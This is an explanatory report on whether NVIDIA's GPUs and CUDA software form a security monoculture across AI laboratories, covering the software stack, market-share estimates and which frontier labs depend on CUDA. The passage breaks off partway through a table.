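# NVIDIA, CUDA and the risk of a hardware and software monoculture in AI

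## The NVIDIA stack and the monoculture argument

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. GPUs were first made to draw video games and are now the most common AI accelerators, chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Programs use NVIDIA's GPUs through CUDA, the company's proprietary platform, which consists of a compiler, a runtime and libraries. Because so many AI developers buy the same chips and install the same software, some security researchers worry that one flaw, or one tampered update from NVIDIA, could harm many of them at once. They call a population of near-identical systems a monoculture, a term from farming, where it means planting a whole field with one variety.

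How justified the worry is depends partly on what the shared software can do, which varies a good deal between layers.

### One training step, from PyTorch to the chip

Training a large AI model means repeating one short procedure many times. The program runs a batch of text or images through the model, compares the predictions with the right answers, works out how much each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nearly all of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has at most a few hundred cores, each good at varied tasks, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once, and its own very fast memory.

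Researchers usually write the procedure in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Facebook started and a foundation of many companies now maintains. For each operation, PyTorch calls a library suited to the hardware, and on an NVIDIA GPU that library is often NVIDIA's. One such library is cuDNN, which NVIDIA describes as a set of optimized operations for training and inference: matrix multiplication, convolution, and attention. Attention is the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The program gives cuDNN a graph of operations, and cuDNN selects an execution plan for the particular GPU. NVIDIA publishes the source code of cuDNN's front end but distributes the back end as compiled code.

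The largest models need thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results. In the simplest arrangement each of N GPUs holds a full copy of the weights w and computes a correction gᵢ from its own share of the batch. The GPUs pool their corrections and every copy makes the same update:

w ← w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η is a small step size. The pooling operation is called all-reduce, and NVIDIA's *NCCL* library performs it between GPUs inside one machine or across many. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* has four built-in backends for such traffic, and NCCL is the one for CUDA GPUs. According to a Packt textbook, the default PyTorch installation for NVIDIA hardware already includes NCCL, so a laboratory can depend on it without having chosen it. In the formula, a false value for a single gᵢ enters the sum and therefore affects every copy of the model.

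The CUDA runtime sits beneath the libraries. Programs use it to reserve GPU memory, copy data and launch the small programs that the GPU executes. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that the runtime rests on a lower-level interface belonging to the driver, the software in the machine's operating system that controls the GPU. Programs can carry their GPU code in PTX, an intermediate language that isn't tied to one generation of chips, and the driver then translates the PTX into the chip's own machine code when the program runs. The driver keeps the translation for reuse and discards it at the next driver upgrade. The exact instructions that a GPU executes can therefore change with a driver update, even if the training program stays the same. A laboratory that writes its own GPU code can do without cuDNN, but its code still goes through NVIDIA's translation tools and driver.

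On Linux, part of the driver runs as modules inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where software has unrestricted access to the machine. NVIDIA ships these modules in an open and a proprietary version, but the choice between them is limited. NVIDIA notes that both versions share the same underlying source code. The parts of the driver outside the kernel are identical, and chips of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the open version. Outsiders can read the source of the open modules, but not of the firmware that the modules load onto the GPU.

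That firmware runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor that initializes and manages the GPU. It is on by default in every generation since Turing (2018). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the files come with the driver, in a folder labeled with the driver's version number, so installing a new driver normally installs new firmware too. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduces a note to Linux developers in which NVIDIA's engineers describe the driver as split between a portion on the host CPU and a portion on the GSP.

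Before the firmware starts, another small processor on the GPU checks that it carries NVIDIA's digital signature. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this sequence on the H100, a data-centre GPU. Because the firmware is closed, they inferred much of the sequence from messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip, and they could not determine which of two security processors performs certain tasks. The Linux kernel documentation for Nova, a newer open driver that is part of Linux itself, describes the same sequence, with a hash, a public key and a signature attached to the firmware image. The GPU therefore still runs NVIDIA's firmware when it uses a different driver, such as Nova.

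The signature check blocks firmware from anyone who lacks NVIDIA's signing key, but it doesn't stop bad firmware that carries a valid signature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, argues that this layer matters most because firmware implements all the other security mechanisms. An attacker who can modify it can disable the GPU's memory isolation, the encryption of data entering and leaving the GPU, and attestation, the cryptographic proof of what the chip is running.

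The chip and its memory are at the bottom of the stack. Code and data must be unencrypted there, as Gu and colleagues point out, because the GPU could not otherwise compute with them. NVIDIA sells a protection called confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic between the GPU and a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) so that the owner of the host cannot read it. But NVIDIA's driver and the processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware negotiate the keys, so NVIDIA's own code remains inside the protection that keeps the cloud provider out.

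The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which sits outside this sequence, gives containers access to the GPU. Cloud providers and laboratories commonly run programs in containers, which package a program with its libraries. The operating system isolates containers from one another, but they all share the host's kernel. A container cannot use the GPU by default. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that after a container is created and before it starts, the toolkit reads the container's configuration and inserts the GPU devices it specifies. The toolkit is open source. It runs on the host, outside the container's isolation, and reads a configuration that a stranger may have written. A mistake in the toolkit can therefore allow a container escape, in which a program breaks out of its container and gains control of the host.

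The table shows how far a flaw or malicious change in each layer could reach. The last column follows from each layer's privileges and is not a list of known attacks.

| Layer | Who writes or makes it | Privileges | What it could read or alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Open-source contributors under a foundation | Those of the user who runs the job | The job's data, weights and results, and any file or password open to that user |
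| cuDNN, NCCL, CUDA runtime | NVIDIA | The same as the job | The same, including the corrections that GPUs exchange |
| Container toolkit | NVIDIA | Administrator rights on the host while a container starts | The host's files and devices, and through them other containers |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA | Unrestricted, inside the operating system's kernel | All memory of that machine, every job on its GPUs, and the machine code they execute |
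| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Control of the GPU, below the operating system | All GPU memory, and any host memory open to the GPU for direct transfers |
| Chip and memory | NVIDIA designs the chip; TSMC and the memory makers manufacture | Everything else runs on it | Any value in the computation |

These limits apply when the driver runs directly on the host. If a cloud provider instead gives each customer on shared hardware a separate virtual machine with its own driver, an attacker who exploits a driver flaw gains control of only that virtual machine and needs a second flaw to get further.

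### What counts as a monoculture

A monoculture here means a population of systems so alike that one flaw is present in most of them. Writers on AI hardware often conflate this risk with three other complaints about NVIDIA.

Market concentration, meaning that there are few sellers, often produces a monoculture, but either can exist without the other. PyTorch has no seller and runs on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, so a flaw in its shared code would also appear in laboratories that own no NVIDIA chips. Conversely, a dominant seller's customers may run different code. According to NVIDIA's documentation, machine code for one major generation of its GPUs will not load on the next. The GSP firmware also comes in separate files for different chip families, so data centres can run the same driver with different firmware. The claim that NVIDIA's customers are a monoculture is therefore incomplete unless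 the layer is specified.

Lock-in is the difficulty of switching to another supplier. Built In's *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia's CUDA Moat*, an opinion piece, attributes CUDA's hold on customers to proprietary libraries, optimized code and two decades of ecosystem development, and predicts that it is weakening. If that prediction is wrong, lock-in would explain why a monoculture lasts, but lock-in alone does not make customers fail together.

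In the strict sense, a single point of failure is one physical thing that everyone depends on, such as the only power line into a building. Ten thousand copies of a driver don't fit that definition, because an attacker who breaks one still has to reach the rest. NVIDIA's release system comes closer, since customers everywhere take their updates from it. The phrase has also become a loose synonym for shared dependence, which makes this distinction easy to miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI models, arguing that when a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, a fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it. This reasoning is similar to the argument about NVIDIA, but it concerns models and provides no evidence about chips.

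### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the monoculture argument runs as follows.

1. NVIDIA supplies most AI accelerators.
2. Training at the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, depends on CUDA.
3. Sites that run the same stack share its flaws.
4. One flaw or one bad release could therefore hit many laboratories at about the same time.
5. More variety in chips and software would reduce the harm.

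This is a reconstruction. Writers on the subject tend to state two or three of the premises and take the rest for granted. An early academic version is *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, a research agenda from 2024, which says that NVIDIA's dominance creates *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024)

The paper lists "over-reliance on a single vendor" as its first concern about hardware. It then lists vendor lock-in alongside supply-chain vulnerabilities without separating the two.

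The most direct statement of the monoculture argument is *Breaking Out of The AI Cage*, the abstract of a talk that researchers from the cloud-security company Wiz gave at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. The researchers claim that "the overwhelming majority of AI applications run on NVIDIA hardware and software" and warn that a vulnerability in "this single point of failure" could let attackers take over AI infrastructure. They had found such a vulnerability, a container escape in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. However, the talk was about cloud providers and the applications on them, so the premise about training at frontier laboratories needs separate evidence.

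In the slides for the talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) advise operators to keep critical software up to date and never to rely on containers as the only barrier between tenants. They recommend virtual machines and hardened containers. None of these measures involves a second brand of chip, so one can accept the first four premises and still think that stronger isolation between tenants is a better investment than more variety.

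The closest thing to an official source for the premise about variety is NIST, the American standards agency, whose catalogue of security controls Thiergart and colleagues build on. NIST says that a diverse set of technologies protects against "common mode failures", including those caused by supply-chain attacks, but adds that diversity brings complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues apply NIST's diversity control only to the encryptors on network links between facilities, which must come from at least two suppliers. For critical components in general, they ask for diverse suppliers "where feasible" and other safeguards where the market offers too little choice.

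The fourth premise is hard to deny but not very informative if "could" means only that a simultaneous failure is possible. To support the argument, it must mean that such a failure is likely enough, and would hit systems close enough together in time, to be worth preventing. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post against secret access mechanisms in chips, describes sound security as layers of safeguards, so that "no single-point vulnerability can compromise or shut down a system". This is a design principle, and the post cannot establish that every customer's system follows it. The Wiz research suggests that only some do. In a second talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Ben-Sasson and Riancho reported that the same toolkit flaw had let them compromise more than ten cloud providers. It gave them no access to other tenants at Microsoft's Azure, but it exposed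 every tenant's models, secrets and source code at DigitalOcean.

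## How large NVIDIA's share is

Published estimates of NVIDIA's share of AI chips run from about 60% to 98%. The lowest, from the research institute Epoch AI, is based on the computing capacity of the accelerators that the main makers have sold since 2022. The highest, from the chip analysis firm TechInsights, is based on the number of GPUs shipped to data centres in 2023. Both can be right, because market share depends on the chips included, the unit of measurement and the period, which headlines tend to leave out.

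NVIDIA's share depends on what one counts and where. It can be measured in chips, money or computing capacity, and it can cover one period's sales or all the hardware customers have accumulated. It can include only GPUs or also other accelerators, above all Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which those companies design mainly for their own data centres and which do not run CUDA. American export controls have made China's market so different from the rest of the world that NVIDIA's share there is a poor guide to its global share.

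### How Epoch AI arrives at its estimate

Chip companies rarely publish the number of units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates unit sales from revenue. For NVIDIA, it starts with the revenue that the company reports each quarter for AI computing hardware, which totaled $111.0 billion for February to October 2025. It splits that total between chip models, using what NVIDIA's executives told investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close to Huang's figure for Hopper and about 15% below it for Blackwell.

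Estimating Google's share requires a different method, because Google buys TPUs for itself and does not disclose how many. In *Data on AI Chip Sales*, the Epoch researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025) start with the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the physical design and production of TPUs. They attribute to Google roughly $12 billion of Broadcom's approximately $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. They then estimate the cost of making each TPU model from its silicon, memory and packaging, and add Broadcom's profit margin of around 60% to get the price. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Dividing Google's spending by the price gives the number of chips.

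The Amazon estimates are the weakest. Epoch first inferred, partly from satellite images of data centres, that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its estimate to match. For Huawei, Epoch combines the counts of outside analysts, who disagree widely. Their totals for one Huawei model in 2024 ranged from 200,000 to 450,000.

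Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them together. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak speeds come from chip specifications, and chips in real use can fall well short of them.

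Epoch reports that NVIDIA accounts for "over 60%" of the total. The individual estimates it published in January 2026 add up to 63% for everything sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, or roughly 65% if Amazon's own number replaces the original Trainium estimate. The true share at the end of 2025 was probably a little higher, because the estimates for the last quarter stop in October for NVIDIA and omit AMD, but cover the whole quarter for Amazon and Huawei.

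However, NVIDIA accounts for only about half of the stock in the same data when measured by number of chips. Google and Amazon have bought millions of chips that are each cheaper and slower than NVIDIA's. The claim that NVIDIA supplies most AI accelerators is therefore well supported when measured by computing capacity, but doubtful when measured by number of chips.

### The apparent fall since 2022

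Epoch's series exaggerates the decline in NVIDIA's share because its data on other makers start later. It puts NVIDIA at 100% in early 2022, when Google was already using TPUs. The dataset includes NVIDIA's chips from the start of 2022, Google's from the last quarter of that year, and Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's only from 2024.

The effect is clearest at the start of 2024, when NVIDIA's share of the capacity sold in a quarter drops to 62%, from 84% in the last quarter of 2023. Three makers' records begin in that quarter. Without them, which leaves only NVIDIA and Google, NVIDIA's share drops from 84% to 82%. Epoch acknowledges the gap but doesn't correct for it, on the grounds that the missing makers accounted for less than 10% of the total when their records began. That is reasonable for estimating how fast the world's computing capacity is growing, which was Epoch's purpose, but it makes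 the early years useless as a baseline for NVIDIA's dominance.

From the start of 2024, when the data cover all five makers, until the third quarter of 2025, NVIDIA's share of quarterly sales stayed between 61% and 65%. NVIDIA lost ground to Google, falling from 82% to 75% of the capacity the two companies added between them, but its other rivals grew more slowly than it did. These numbers give little support to claims that NVIDIA's share of the world market fell quickly in this period.

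### Units, capacity and cost

A single pair of chips is enough to show how much the choice of measure matters. In the first quarter of 2024, NVIDIA was selling the H100 and its close relative the H200, while Google was buying large numbers of the TPU v5e, a small chip that it uses mainly for running finished models. NVIDIA's share of the pair is

share = n₁w₁ / (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of NVIDIA and Google chips, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that each chip receives. For a share of units both weights are 1. For a share of capacity the weights are 1 and about 0.2, because a TPU v5e has a fifth of the H100's peak speed. For a share of cost they are the prices, about $25,000 and $2,700. Epoch's estimates for the quarter give these results:

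| Measure | NVIDIA H100 and H200 | Google TPU v5e | NVIDIA's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 550,503 | 416,458 | 57% |
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 550,503 | 82,702 | 87% |
| Cost | $13.76 billion | $1.13 billion | 92% |

Epoch's range is about 467,000 to 647,000 for the NVIDIA chips and about 307,000 to 548,000 for the TPUs, so its estimates are less precise than the exact figures suggest. If the true counts were at opposite ends of those ranges, NVIDIA's share of units could be as low as 46% or as high as 68%, and its share of capacity as low as 81% or as high as 91%. Even in these extreme cases, its share of capacity is well above its share of units.

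NVIDIA's share is larger when measured by cost than by capacity because Epoch records what the final buyer pays. NVIDIA's customers pay NVIDIA's profit margin, which Epoch puts at around 75% of the price, while Google designs the TPU itself and pays only Broadcom's smaller margin. Per unit of capacity, the TPU v5e cost Google a little over half as much as an H100 cost NVIDIA's customers. A share of revenue therefore partly reflects pricing power. If NVIDIA had charged half as much for the same H100s, its share of the combined cost would have been 86% instead of 92%.

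Epoch also plans to start using the average price that all buyers pay for TPUs. Google was the only direct buyer until 2026, when Broadcom planned to begin selling them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. If those customers pay more than Google does, this change alone will lower NVIDIA's share by cost.

### The estimates of 80% to 98%

Commentators often say that NVIDIA earns 80–90% of AI chip revenue, but this range has no clear original source. To help test it, the table shows NVIDIA's share of sales in the first three quarters of 2025 against three sets of chipmakers, calculated from Epoch's January 2026 estimates.

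| Makers included | Units | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | 43% | 62% | 77% |
| The same without Huawei | 46% | 64% | 84% |
| NVIDIA and AMD only | 91% | 93% | 96% |

Epoch's later estimates for Amazon are lower, and using them changes the top row to roughly 47%, 65% and 79%. So 80–90% is a plausible figure for NVIDIA's share of accelerator spending by buyers outside China. It is too high for NVIDIA's share of chips or capacity unless the count leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which were not on open sale at the time.

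Huawei makes up a much larger share of the cost column than of the capacity column. In those nine months, by Epoch's estimates, Huawei's chips cost their buyers $11.3 billion and Google's TPUs cost $8.9 billion, although the TPUs had nearly five times the capacity. Chinese buyers without full access to NVIDIA's best products paid a great deal for each unit of computing. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world's AI hardware runs a particular company's software.

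TechInsights' 98% is NVIDIA's share of GPU units, which excludes other chips such as Google's TPUs. TheCCPress, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that NVIDIA made 3.76 million of the 3.85 million GPUs shipped to data centres in 2023. Epoch estimates that Google received about a million TPUs that year. Adding them to TechInsights' total would lower NVIDIA's share to about 77%.

TechInsights evidently also used a broad definition of a data-centre GPU, since its NVIDIA count is nearly three times Epoch's 1.3 million for the same year. Epoch counts only the flagship AI models, not lower-grade data-centre cards such as the L40, which probably explains some of the difference. The 98% figure may well be accurate for 2023, but it excludes the most important alternatives to NVIDIA and is now three years old.

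The same article attributes to the market-research firm IDC an estimate that NVIDIA held about 92% of the data-centre accelerator market in 2025, supposedly including some of the cloud companies' own chips. If the estimate refers to units, it is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which NVIDIA's share falls below half when the count includes TPUs and Trainium. IDC may have counted few or no custom chips, since its figure is very close to the 91% share NVIDIA has when only its chips and AMD's are counted. The article also cites a Bank of America projection that NVIDIA's share will fall to roughly 75% by 2030, but by Epoch's measure of capacity it was already below 75% in 2025.

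### NVIDIA's results in late 2026

NVIDIA's own accounts are more reliable than any of these estimates, but they give only the company's sales, and calculating a market share also requires the size of the whole market. In November 2026 NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Data-centre sales made up $107.6 billion of this, 110% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as in the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2025. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from other customers.

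These results show that the number of NVIDIA systems in service is growing very fast, but not that NVIDIA's share is growing, because Google, Amazon and Huawei may have more than doubled their output too. Epoch estimates that 15–20% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in recent years came from the cables and switches that connect accelerators. Comparing NVIDIA's full $107.6 billion with its rivals' revenue from chips alone would therefore overstate NVIDIA's share.

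### China

China is the one large market where NVIDIA's lead has clearly shrunk. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives IDC's figures for 2025, via Reuters. NVIDIA supplied 2.2 million of the about 4 million AI cards shipped, or 55%, down from a claimed 95% before the American export controls. BTW Media's fuller breakdown of the same data attributes 812,000 cards to Huawei, 265,000 to Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, and about 160,000 to AMD.

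NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market continued to fall in 2026. IDC put NVIDIA at 34% and Huawei at 28% of AI-chip shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, gives NVIDIA's shipments as 678,000 accelerators, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei's as 572,000. NVIDIA assumed no revenue from data-centre accelerators in China in its sales forecasts of August and November 2026.

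NVIDIA's share in China also depends on whether the category is GPUs or all accelerators. Most of the Chinese makers' accelerators are not GPUs. Shipments of non-GPU accelerators reached 1.016 million in the first half of 2026, overtaking GPUs for the first time, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). GPU shipments were just under a million. If IDC counts all of NVIDIA's accelerators as GPUs, NVIDIA had more than two-thirds of China's GPU shipments but only a third of the accelerator market.

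IDC's count for NVIDIA in China is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's. The two agree closely on Huawei, at 812,000 and 800,000 chips for 2025. But IDC counts 2.2 million NVIDIA cards of all kinds, while Epoch's estimates include only about 533,000 H20s, the reduced-speed chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. IDC did not specify which NVIDIA products it had counted, as 凤凰网 notes in its report on the 2026 figures. Cheaper cards that Epoch leaves out could explain part of the gap. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI (2026) does not model, could also contribute, though it is unclear whether IDC would have counted them.

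Depending on the mix of products, NVIDIA could have ranked first in China by number of cards but second by computing capacity. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed. If all 2.2 million NVIDIA cards were of that class, they would amount to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, below the 528,000 that Epoch attributes to Huawei's 2025 output. The 55% is therefore best read as NVIDIA's share of cards, not of computing capacity.

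NVIDIA's smaller share in China has little effect on the world total, because Chinese companies held just over 5% of cumulative capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The number of machines in China that a flaw in NVIDIA's software could affect has probably grown, even though the number of rivals' chips has grown faster. By IDC's count, NVIDIA shipped almost 2.9 million more cards there between January 2025 and June 2026.

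### The share that matters for security

The reach of a flaw or a bad update depends on how many machines in service run the affected version of a component, not on last quarter's revenue. Cumulative sales are a better guide to that number than annual sales, because data centres keep their chips for several years. However, Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. Most of the rest were presumably new chips waiting for buildings, power or installation.

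Which component has the flaw makes a larger difference. Suppose a flaw existed only in the firmware for Blackwell GPUs. Epoch's January 2026 estimates put Blackwell chips at about 27% of the NVIDIA accelerators sold since 2022 and 56% of their capacity, because each B200 counts as two and a half H100s. Blackwell's share of all makers' accelerators was roughly one in eight by number and a little over a third by capacity. The number of machines matters to an attacker who wants to steal a model from any one of them, while capacity is needed to estimate how much AI training would stop if every affected machine had to shut down.

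A flaw in code that every version of the driver shares would reach much further, affecting Hopper and Blackwell systems as well as the gaming and workstation GPUs that Epoch leaves out of its count. A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit would affect only the hosts that have it installed, whichever generation of chip they contain. In each case, operators who had not yet installed the faulty release, or had already replaced it, would be unaffected.

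No published market share accounts for driver versions, firmware versions or the use of containers. NVIDIA's share of roughly 65% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much of the world's AI computing capacity a flaw confined to NVIDIA's products could directly affect, setting aside the smaller makers that Epoch doesn't track. A real flaw could affect far less, and estimating how much would require an inventory of the software at each site, which operators have good reasons to keep secret.

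## Which frontier laboratories depend on CUDA

Much frontier training uses CUDA, but it is an overstatement to say that nearly all of it does. OpenAI and SpaceXAI train on NVIDIA's chips, and Meta mostly does too. Google DeepMind relies mainly on Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's chips probably provided between 50% and 70% of the computing capacity that these five American developers used.

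The range is wide because the companies disclose little. They sometimes name the chips that trained a particular model but rarely publish a full inventory, so outsiders have to estimate the mix from electricity use, spending and satellite images.

### OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at a site in Abilene, Texas, that runs NVIDIA's GB200 systems, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its earlier models on NVIDIA's GPUs too.

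The evidence that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was trained on NVIDIA chips comes mostly from NVIDIA. Jensen Huang wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, he had sold them. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Brockman's statement confirms the size of the run but doesn't say who made the chips. Still, there is little reason to doubt Huang's claim, because he was replying to the builder of the Abilene campus, who had said the model was trained there.

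Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity cannot confirm that OpenAI depends on NVIDIA, because it assumes that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that NVIDIA sold. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch reasonably assumes that OpenAI's deals for AMD, Amazon and Broadcom chips had not reached a significant scale by then.

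OpenAI's contracted capacity differs greatly from its existing fleet. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), OpenAI had contracted for 26 gigawatts by July 2026, made up of 10 of NVIDIA systems, 6 of AMD GPUs and 10 of custom chips made with Broadcom. Most of that capacity did not exist yet. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply 457 megawatts of this AMD capacity, starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028. That is about a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

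OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that samples of the chip were running one of its models in the lab, and it planned the first deployment for the end of the year. Jalapeño could therefore handle much of ChatGPT's traffic while OpenAI still trains its models with CUDA.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has most of its capacity in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch's chip counts for them come largely from company statements. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Colossus 2 probably held another 110,000 Blackwells, all NVIDIA chips. The company also rented cloud capacity, including 20,000 H100s from Oracle on which it trained Grok 2.

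Meta's hardware is more varied than its published training runs suggest. It trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000. Yet Epoch estimates that about 20% of the computing capacity Meta owned at the end of 2025 came from AMD chips. Nobody outside the company knows how it divides those chips between its frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) maps training hardware from public reports and links Meta to Google's chips as well as AMD's.

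### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google is the clearest counterexample to the claim that frontier laboratories depend on CUDA. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 put the computing capacity Google owned at 3.73 million H100-equivalents in TPUs and 1.23 million in NVIDIA chips. DeepMind can use perhaps half of Google's working capacity. Google Cloud rents out both kinds of chip, and many of the NVIDIA GPUs presumably serve its outside customers, so TPUs probably make up more of DeepMind's capacity than the 75% they make up of Google's. Google has since agreed to rent 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026, although the terms do not show whether they are for DeepMind.

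Anthropic uses the most varied hardware of the five laboratories. It wrote in April 2026 that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD is now a fourth supplier. According to the headline of *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026), Anthropic already uses AMD's MI355X. The first gigawatt of MI450s is due in the first half of 2027.

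Epoch estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025, with a range of 35% to 70%. Semafor reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. At the 871 watts per chip that Epoch assumes, a million chips would draw 63% of Anthropic's estimated power, above Epoch's median but within its range.

Even so, Trainium may not be Anthropic's main training chip. According to Semafor, most of the million chips handled inference, and Anthropic trained on some of them in the evenings, pausing when customer demand rose in the morning. Yet *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, while research took the larger part. If both patterns held at the same time, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs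 did more of the training than their share of the fleet implies. Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider", but some of that training may run on NVIDIA GPUs, which Amazon also rents to Anthropic.

Anthropic's use of NVIDIA hardware grew sharply in 2026. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which equals nearly a quarter of the computing capacity it was using at the end of 2025. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, all for NVIDIA GPUs. A company that can use four kinds of chip may still buy more from NVIDIA when NVIDIA's chips are the ones available.

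### DeepSeek and Zhipu

Chinese laboratories have a stronger reason to leave CUDA because American export controls limit which NVIDIA chips they can buy. Among notable laboratories, Ríos and colleagues found Huawei's Ascend chips in the published training documents of only Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on NVIDIA GPUs. Press reports suggest that it trained V4 on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips and serves it on Huawei's Ascend 950, but DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports do not confirm the training hardware.

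These cases show that Chinese developers can train without CUDA, but not that they no longer need it. The reports don't establish whether Huawei's chips were used for all of V4's main training run or only for some later stage, and the difference is important. Ríos and colleagues conclude that NVIDIA keeps its central position in China while developers add domestic chips to their fleets. Alibaba, for example, reportedly uses both NVIDIA's GPUs and chips from its own chip company.

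### NVIDIA's part of the five largest fleets

Epoch's estimates make it possible to put a rough number on the American laboratories' dependence. If laboratory i has capacity nᵢ and a fraction fᵢ of that is NVIDIA's, then NVIDIA's part of the total is

share = (n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … + n₅f₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

The capacities are medians for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Estimating NVIDIA's share requires assumptions about which chips each laboratory used. If OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used only NVIDIA chips, DeepMind used only TPUs, and Anthropic used no NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA's share was 3.35 million of 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 55%. Anthropic certainly had some NVIDIA GPUs, and in Epoch's model about 0.65 million H100-equivalents of its capacity were not Trainium. Counting all of that as NVIDIA's raises the share to 65%, which is too high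 because some of it was TPUs.

Both results ignore Meta's AMD chips and any NVIDIA chips at DeepMind. The table's low case assumes that AMD chips make up 20% of the Meta-owned capacity used by Meta's frontier laboratory. The high case assumes that DeepMind has the same proportion of NVIDIA chips as Google as a whole.

| Laboratory | Capacity, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | NVIDIA, low case | NVIDIA, high case |
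|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0 | 0.65 |
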